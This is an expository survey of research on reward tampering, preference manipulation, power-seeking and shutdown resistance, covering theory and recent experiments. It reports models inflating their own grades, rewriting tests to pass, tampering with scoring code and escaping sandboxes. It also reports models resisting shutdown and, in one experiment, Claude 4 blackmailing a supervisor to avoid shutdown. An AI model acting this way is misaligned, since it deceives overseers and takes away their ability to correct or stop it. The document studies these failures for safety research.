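| By its present reward function, taking into account that later changes would alter its behaviour | Avoids the user and collects the rocks | 2 | −2 |
| By its present reward function, ignoring later changes | Passes the user, who corrects it, and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

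The robot in the first row adds up R(state at time t; reward function at time t), so it gains by making the later functions more generous. The other two robots add up R(state at time t; reward function now). Later functions don't directly affect this total, so making them more generous doesn't raise it. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this remedy in 2007 for programs that can rewrite themselves.

The robot in the second row has another incentive. It foresees that a corrected reward function would make it collect diamonds later, which is a bad result by its present function. Its action now affects its later reward function, which affects its later actions and, through them, the state of the world. It therefore protects its reward function from everyone, including the user, and does worse for the user than the robot that tampers.

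The third robot plans as if it would follow its present function forever, although it will follow whatever function it has at the time. It has no reason to avoid correction, but also no reason to protect the function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between the last two designs depends on whether allowing correction or preventing accidental changes matters more.

Their proofs assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents can read the function, a robot may rewrite it to convince them that the robot will cooperate. A robot that judges plans by its present reward function can also give that function false input. In another version of the example, the robot can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera, which leaves the function itself unchanged.

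To prevent this, Everitt and colleagues suggest computing the reward from the agent's beliefs instead of its camera image, much as Hibbard proposed. A robot that knows about the tape doesn't believe it has more diamonds. But the reward function then has to interpret the robot's beliefs correctly, and an agent that foresees the effect of changing its world model may resist improvements to that model.

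Another design treats the user's corrections as evidence about an intended reward that the agent can't change. In the example, such a robot goes straight to the user to learn what to collect. It may also seek information in unwelcome ways, such as questioning the user forcefully, or ignore a genuine correction that it judges uninformative. None of these designs helps the designer write a good reward function.

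### Experiments with language models

Africa and Ting tested whether language models learn to inflate their own grades. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do arithmetic, judge whether film reviews were positive, and summarize news. In one condition, the model graded its own answer and received that grade as its reward. In another, it also graded itself, but its reward came from an external score.

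When Llama's grade for its own summaries was the reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. Its accuracy was about 0.20 under ordinary training, which used an external score and no self-grading. The incentive explains only part of the gap between grades and accuracy, which was about 0.92 when the grades set the reward and still about 0.55 when they had no effect on it. Accuracy here means word overlap with a reference summary, so a model could give a decent summary a high grade and still appear overconfident. The results for film reviews are clearer. Grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.20 when they set the reward, and were close to or below accuracy when they didn't.

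An agent can tamper with its grades and still do the task. Mistral inflated its grades for arithmetic but still answered 75% of the questions correctly, so an evaluator who saw only competent answers could miss the inflation.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tests larger models on text versions of the small environments from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In one environment, the agent earns points for tomatoes that appear watered, and stepping on a particular square makes them all appear watered. A hidden score counts only the tomatoes that are actually watered.

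| Model | Observed score | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

These gaps don't show that the models meant to deceive themselves, because the prompts described neither the goal nor the reward and a model could have stepped on the square by accident. In a different environment, a boat race, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, out of a possible 45 or so. Çağatan and Zhao emphasize that it still did worse than Qwen3-235B-Thinking did without instructions, but such a large improvement suggests that missing instructions caused much of the failure.

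In programming, the equivalent of the sensor is often a test file. A model in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) learned during training to replace the tests of its code with statements that always pass. The researchers had let it edit the tests to study this behaviour, and they point out that a developer could withhold that permission. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) supports this advice. Its agents build machine-learning models in a workspace that also contains the scoring program. Attempts to tamper with that program were common, and locking it eliminated them.

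Locks are easy to add and developers should use them, but Everitt and colleagues doubt that they will keep working as agents become more capable. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had already got around the isolation that OpenAI intended.

It remains unclear how often models tamper without such an invitation. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) examines two studies of reward hacking and finds a consistent but weak signal. In one of them, Carson Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. The models then sometimes rewrote their own reward function without being trained to, and further training didn't eliminate the behaviour. But the behaviour occurred in fewer than 1% of attempts, and only after a training sequence that might never occur naturally.

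### When the agent can change what the user wants

A designer can protect a test by locking its file, but has no similar way to keep a user's preferences fixed. Suppose a recommendation service shows a user only one of two programmes, X or Y. The user rates X at 6 and Y at 3. Each showing of Y raises its rating by 2, up to a maximum of 9, while the rating of X stays the same.

| Number of showings | Total for X | Total for Y, using the rating at each showing | Total for Y, using the present rating |
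|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 18 | 15 | 9 |
| 5 | 30 | 33 | 15 |
| 10 | 60 | 78 | 30 |

A service that maximizes ratings as they come in will show X if it plans three showings ahead and Y if it plans ten ahead. By the user's present preferences, X is better in both cases.

Shorter planning doesn't always help. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use clickbait as a counterexample. Clickbait attracts users at first but makes them trust the service less later, so a service that plans only for the next click will choose clickbait that one planning further ahead would avoid.

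The numbers also don't show whether raising the rating of Y is wrong. Y could be a conspiracy channel, or it could be opera, which many people dislike until they have heard some. Carroll and colleagues point out that two stories with exactly the same mathematics can call for opposite judgements. The designer therefore needs a standard that says which of the user's preferences count. They compare eight, most of which fall into four groups:

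| Preferences that count | Choice over ten showings | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Present: what the user wants now | X | Holds users to views they might have outgrown |
| Later: what the user wants at each moment, or at the end | Y | Rewards the agent for making users easier to please |
| Informed: what the user would want with better knowledge or judgement | Depends on what the user would conclude | Someone has to decide which judgement is the right one |
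| Uninfluenced: what the user would want if the agent did nothing | X, unless the user would have come to like Y anyway | Gives up helpful influence, such as teaching |

Under the present standard, an assistant can still have a reason to influence the user. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. If he becomes one, he will hate it. An assistant that serves his present ambition will urge him to become a poet and keep him from quitting, however miserable he becomes.

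Carroll and colleagues compare the later standard with the common practice of training language models on people's judgements of finished answers, which rewards a model for any means of winning approval, including flattery.

They also propose a standard that considers every version of the user the agent could bring about, instead of selecting one set of preferences. The agent may follow a plan only if all these versions would find the result at least as good as the agent doing nothing. Among the plans that meet this condition, the standard rules out any plan if another is better for one version and no worse for the rest. In their main example, a man hates conspiracy videos now but would love them after watching some, and the only plan that passes is to do nothing. In the example with X and Y, the standard can instead be too permissive. If doing nothing means an empty screen worth 0, both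 programmes pass, because every version of the user rates both above 0 and neither programme is better for one version without being worse for another. The present user prefers X and the later user prefers Y.

These examples show that each standard can fail, but they don't show how often. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the agent knows exactly how preferences will change. Real agents don't know this, so they have to deal with that uncertainty as well as choose a standard.

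Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that designers should stop looking for preferences that no one has influenced. People form preferences by acting, using tools and answering questions, so even asking users what they want can change it. Schools and public health campaigns also shape preferences on purpose. Kanwal and Tran want designers to govern how an AI system influences its users, for example by checking whether people endorse the changes on reflection. This approach fits the opera case well, but people who have been successfully manipulated may also endorse the changes, so endorsement afterwards can't be the only test.

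### Denying credit for influence

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the agent's reason to influence preferences, without saying which preferences are best. The designer names a protected variable, such as the user's ratings. The agent then evaluates each action as follows:

1. Predict how the protected variable would develop if the agent took a default action.
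2. Predict the action's effects on everything else, using the values from step 1 for the protected variable.
3. Add up the reward, and choose the action with the highest total.

If the default leaves the rating of Y at 3, ten showings of Y count for 30 and ten of X count for 60. The service shows X because it gets no credit for raising ratings.

In the researchers' own example, a robot is fetching ice cream. A long path earns 1 because the ice cream melts. A short path earns 10, but someone is standing on it, and the robot could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them in and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates the short path as if the person were still there, so it takes the long one. If the person falls in for some other reason, this agent takes the short path and would have no reason to pull them out, because the method removes good reasons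 to affect the protected variable along with the bad ones.

The method also doesn't prevent side effects. If the user already rates Y at 7, the service will show Y for that reason alone, and the rating will still rise to 9. Farquhar and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated recommendation service, where users became more interested in whatever they saw. Their method slowed this drift with little loss of accuracy but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is therefore safe only if the agent's unintended changes are harmless, which they say is hard to prove.

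Step 1 involves the same choice of standard. Holding ratings at their present values resembles the present standard, and predicting how they would develop naturally resembles the uninfluenced one. The would-be poet's assistant could still push him into poetry under either approach, because it gets credit for his career and ignores how the career affects his preferences.

The designer also needs a causal model of the user. Experiments alone can't identify effects of this kind over more than one step, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions. Someone must also decide which variables to protect. Protecting political opinions makes sense for a news service, but a tutoring program that got no credit for increasing a pupil's interest in mathematics would have no reason to encourage it.

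## Failures from seeking control and resisting correction

The rock-collecting robot in the previous section avoided its user because a corrected reward function would have made it collect fewer rocks. Many other goals would give an agent the same reason to avoid correction, along with reasons to keep running, gather resources and keep its options open. Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) made this argument, and Bostrom calls these subgoals convergent because they help with a wide range of final goals. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, builds on it to argue that agents much more intelligent than people would plausibly have incentives to seek power over humans if their objectives were faulty.

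### How a planner arrives at these subgoals

Suppose the delivery robot's planning domain lists "the robot is on" as a condition of every action. Staying on is then a subgoal at every step, and this would also be true if the robot's goal were to paint a door or sweep a floor.

This subgoal has no effect if nothing can switch the robot off. But suppose a technician will switch it off at 4 pm, before the delivery is finished, and the domain includes an action that keeps the technician away. The planner will add that action to the plan just as it would add opening a locked door, even if it has no fear of being switched off.

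The other subgoals arise in similar ways. Most plans use battery charge or money, so a planner that doesn't yet know its next task has a reason to collect both. If part B may or may not turn up, a plan that can handle either case is better than one that can't. And a planner that predicts its own later actions will find that it won't finish the delivery if someone gives it a new goal at 3 pm.

The task limits these subgoals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gives the example of an agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would delay the milk, so it would be irrational.

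### When most goals favour staying on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that, under certain conditions, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. The proof covers Markov decision processes in which an agent moves between a finite number of states, always knows its current state, and collects a reward in each.

In a small example, an agent can first go left to "off", which it can never leave, or right to a junction. From the junction it can go to A, B or C, where it then stays. The agent maximizes its average reward per step over an unlimited time, so only the reward in its final state matters.

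Suppose the four final states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. "Off" has the highest reward in 6 of the 24 possible orders, so the agent goes left in those and right in the other 18. Any four different numbers give the same result. If there were nine final states on the right instead of three, the agent would go right in 90% of the orders, up from 75%.

Turner and colleagues define "most" by swapping rewards between states in this way. A statement holds for most reward functions if, among the rearrangements of any reward function, it is true at least as often as its opposite. Their main theorem concerns two sets of long-run outcomes, D and D′, that share no states with the agent's other worthwhile options. If D contains a copy of D′ with the states renamed, then for most reward functions D is at least as likely as D′ to contain the best outcome. In the example, {A, B, C} contains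 a copy of {off}. Since shutdown is usually a state the agent can't leave, Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind tend to avoid it.

They also measure the power that a state s gives an agent:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward in s, V(s) is the most the agent can earn from s onwards, and the average is over possible reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward counts for each step of delay. If rewards are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, "off" has a power of 1/2. The junction has a power of 3/4, the expected value of the highest of three rewards.

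The theorem requires an agent that acts optimally and cares about the distant future. If γ were 0, the agent in the example would compare only "off" with the junction, and each would have the higher reward in half of the rearrangements. The theorem also gives every rearrangement equal weight, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers don't choose rewards at random. They conjecture that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they haven't proved it.

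In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to connect this kind of result to training. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in training. In a new situation, most of these functions may favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that training also affects behaviour in situations it didn't include. For example, someone who has never seen an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal it, and a model that has learned about theft can apply what it learned to snakes. He accepts that current training may include too few shutdown requests. His objection defeats the assumption that all these reward functions are equally likely, but it doesn't show what a model will learn about shutdown.

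### Whether agents would pursue power

Gallow distinguishes having something from pursuing it. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because trying would take time and might fail. So an argument that power is useful doesn't show that an agent will seek it.

Gallow tests the argument on a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires. In a one-off choice between two acts, such desires are equally likely to favour either. In other choices, he finds biases towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later. The last bias resembles Turner and colleagues' result, but Gallow shows that it isn't the same as self-preservation. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. An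 agent with random desires will probably play, because roulette can lead to more choices.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original argument. He defines power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one position extends this range in every direction beyond what another allows, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will prefer it, and will accept some loss or risk to reach it. Survival is usually such a position, because a surviving agent could do nothing and get roughly the same result as if it had been destroyed.

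But many positions can't be ranked this way. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

| Agent | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of favouring one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (one outcome worth 0, the rest 1) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
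| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, the rest 0) | 0.33 | 0.50 |

An agent's goals determine which position gives it more useful power, so Tarsney concludes that the argument often yields no prediction. The argument is more predictive if an agent could gain almost complete control, because that would help with nearly any goal. An office robot has no such opportunity, and even a very capable agent may lack one if it has many rivals.

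Thorstad adds that an agent may have several goals. Staying on may help it calculate digits of π, but if it also values human welfare, it has a reason to accept shutdown when continuing to run would cause a catastrophe. Defenders can reply that designers can't be sure an agent values human welfare, and that shutdown matters most when it doesn't.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the claim about preserving goals. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal isn't being irrational, because it can take every step the goal requires before the change and no longer has the goal afterwards. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong page replies that an agent may judge all future states by its present values. The rock-collecting robot did this, so changing its goal made its predicted future worse. The objection therefore weakens the claim that rationality alone leads agents to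 preserve their goals, but designers could still build agents that resist changes to them.

### Whether language models plan in this way

The essay *Two Tales of AI Takeover* accepts that language models can have goals in the sense that a trained rat does. A rat placed further from its lever will walk further to reach it. But the essay argues that predictions of AI takeover also assume that a model forms preferences about outcomes beyond its current task, keeps the same preferences across contexts, and plans to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest. A model could work around obstacles to help each user without forming such preferences or planning to satisfy them.

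However, as Tarsney points out, developers can put a language model inside an agent that plans towards a stated objective. A goal for the current task is enough to give such an agent a reason to avoid interruption. OpenAI's agents went beyond their sandboxes in 2026 while pursuing tasks of this kind. Training can also lead an agent to value a subgoal for its own sake, as it did with the agent that stayed at the top of the ladder. The doubt about planning is therefore a stronger objection to the prediction that an agent will pursue power lastingly than to the prediction that it will sometimes resist being stopped during a task.

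### Why a preference for shutdown is not enough

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues described a "corrigible" agent, which would avoid these problems. It tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops. In 2024, Elliott Thornley described a narrower version, an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

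In Boutilier's logic, adding the conditional preference I(off | pressed) makes the robot shut down once someone has pressed the button. But in the best worlds overall, the robot is on and the button is unpressed. If the robot controls the button, it doesn't treat "pressed" as a fixed fact, so it derives the goal of keeping the button unpressed.

Adding a reward for shutdown doesn't solve this either. Suppose finishing the task is worth 10, and the chance that the button is pressed is 10% if the robot interferes, 50% if the robot leaves it alone and 100% if the robot presses it.

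| Value of being shut down | Interfere | Leave alone | Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 10.5 | 12.5 | 15 |

The robot leaves the button alone only if the two values are exactly equal, and even then it has no positive reason to. It also has no reason to repair a broken button.

Thornley proves a general version of this result. He assumes that:

- the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available;
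- if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z;
- it prefers a higher chance of something better;
- it doesn't mind probability moving between options it likes equally;
- it plans by predicting its own later choices;
- it cares about the results of interfering with the button, but not about the interference itself.

Such an agent reliably prevents the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and reliably presses the button if it prefers what it expects with the button pressed.

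A designer can try to avoid this problem by dropping the last assumption and making the agent averse to interfering with the shutdown button, much like one of Weld and Etzioni's "dont-disturb" constraints. The aversion has to cover every way of influencing the button, including persuading the person who would press it, and Thornley argues that it would be difficult to train. Thorstad replies that an agent that respects people's wishes would already have this aversion. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds in the street but drops it when told to. This is a good reply for agents whose values are mostly sound, but it is less reassuring for agents whose values have gone wrong, which are the ones people most need to shut down.

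Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) take another approach, based on Thornley's proposals. They train agents to have no preference between futures of different lengths, so the agents gain nothing by delaying shutdown. In small grid worlds, these agents learned to choose between the available lengths almost at random and to collect nearly as many coins as each length allowed. Thorstad objects that choosing at random makes agents collect less overall. If an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run or 100 by extending it, picking each length half the time yields an average of 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent collects 100. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this. The loss may be acceptable if people would rather decide for themselves how long the agent runs.

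### The off-switch game

An agent may also accept shutdown because a human's decision to switch it off is evidence about what is best for that human. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can bypass the off switch and act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

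Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which.

- Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human blocks the harmful action.

The robot therefore keeps its off switch, for the same reason that it would ask a useful question. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a human who never errs, deferring is never worse than the alternatives. Its advantage over the better of the other two options is

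min(P(good) × average gain, P(bad) × average loss),

which here is min(6, 8) = 6. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The result weakens if the human makes mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability q, deferring is worth 6 − 14q. This value is 4.6 at q = 10% and negative above about 43%, where the robot does better to switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a different model of error, in which people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, but the pattern is similar.

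A robot that is more confident in its action has less to gain from deferring:

| Probability that the action is good | Act | Defer to a perfect human | Defer to a human who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

In the last two rows, the robot facing a fallible human bypasses the switch. This may be the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But the robot would make the same choice if its confidence were misplaced. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that a robot facing a human of limited rationality will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty may not be enough.

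The game also assumes that the robot already wants what is best for the human. An agent that only wants to deliver parts would learn nothing relevant to its goal from the human's decision.

### Experiments on shutdown and goal preservation

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) ran what Thorstad considers the most comprehensive test of shutdown resistance. They gave 13 models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models tested, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of attempts.

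These rates come from a version in which the instructions told the models to finish the task but didn't ask them to allow shutdown. When the researchers added that request, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when it was told to allow shutdown even if this interrupted its task, and to 2% when it was told that this instruction took priority over all others.

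The models may have been trying to stay on, or they may have had two conflicting instructions and followed the one about the task. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, tested the second explanation on three leading models by making the strengthened shutdown request clearer. Resistance disappeared when they told the models exactly how to let the shutdown happen. It also disappeared when they said a more capable system would replace the model. An agent trying to preserve itself should have resisted replacement most strongly, so the result favours confusion about instructions.

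Even so, a person who needs to stop an agent in an emergency may not word the request carefully. The original result shows that a task instruction alone can lead a model to resist, as the argument about subgoals predicts. The test involved only mathematics problems, so it doesn't show how models would behave if continuing could cause serious harm.

In a 2025 experiment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Conflicting instructions are a less obvious explanation for this result, but the researchers had written a story that supplied both a motive and a means, so the model may have been continuing a plot it recognized. Repeating the test with the affair but no planned shutdown would help to show whether the threat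 of shutdown caused the blackmail.

A model that keeps pursuing an old goal may not be trying to protect it. The models that kept maximizing profit may have missed the change in their instructions. A test of goal preservation would have to announce the change in advance and give the model a way to affect whether it happens. It should also include a version in which the announced change leaves the goal unchanged. If the model interferes equally often in both versions, it may be objecting to the interruption or misreading its instructions. If it interferes only when its goal is about to change, it is more likely to be protecting the goal.
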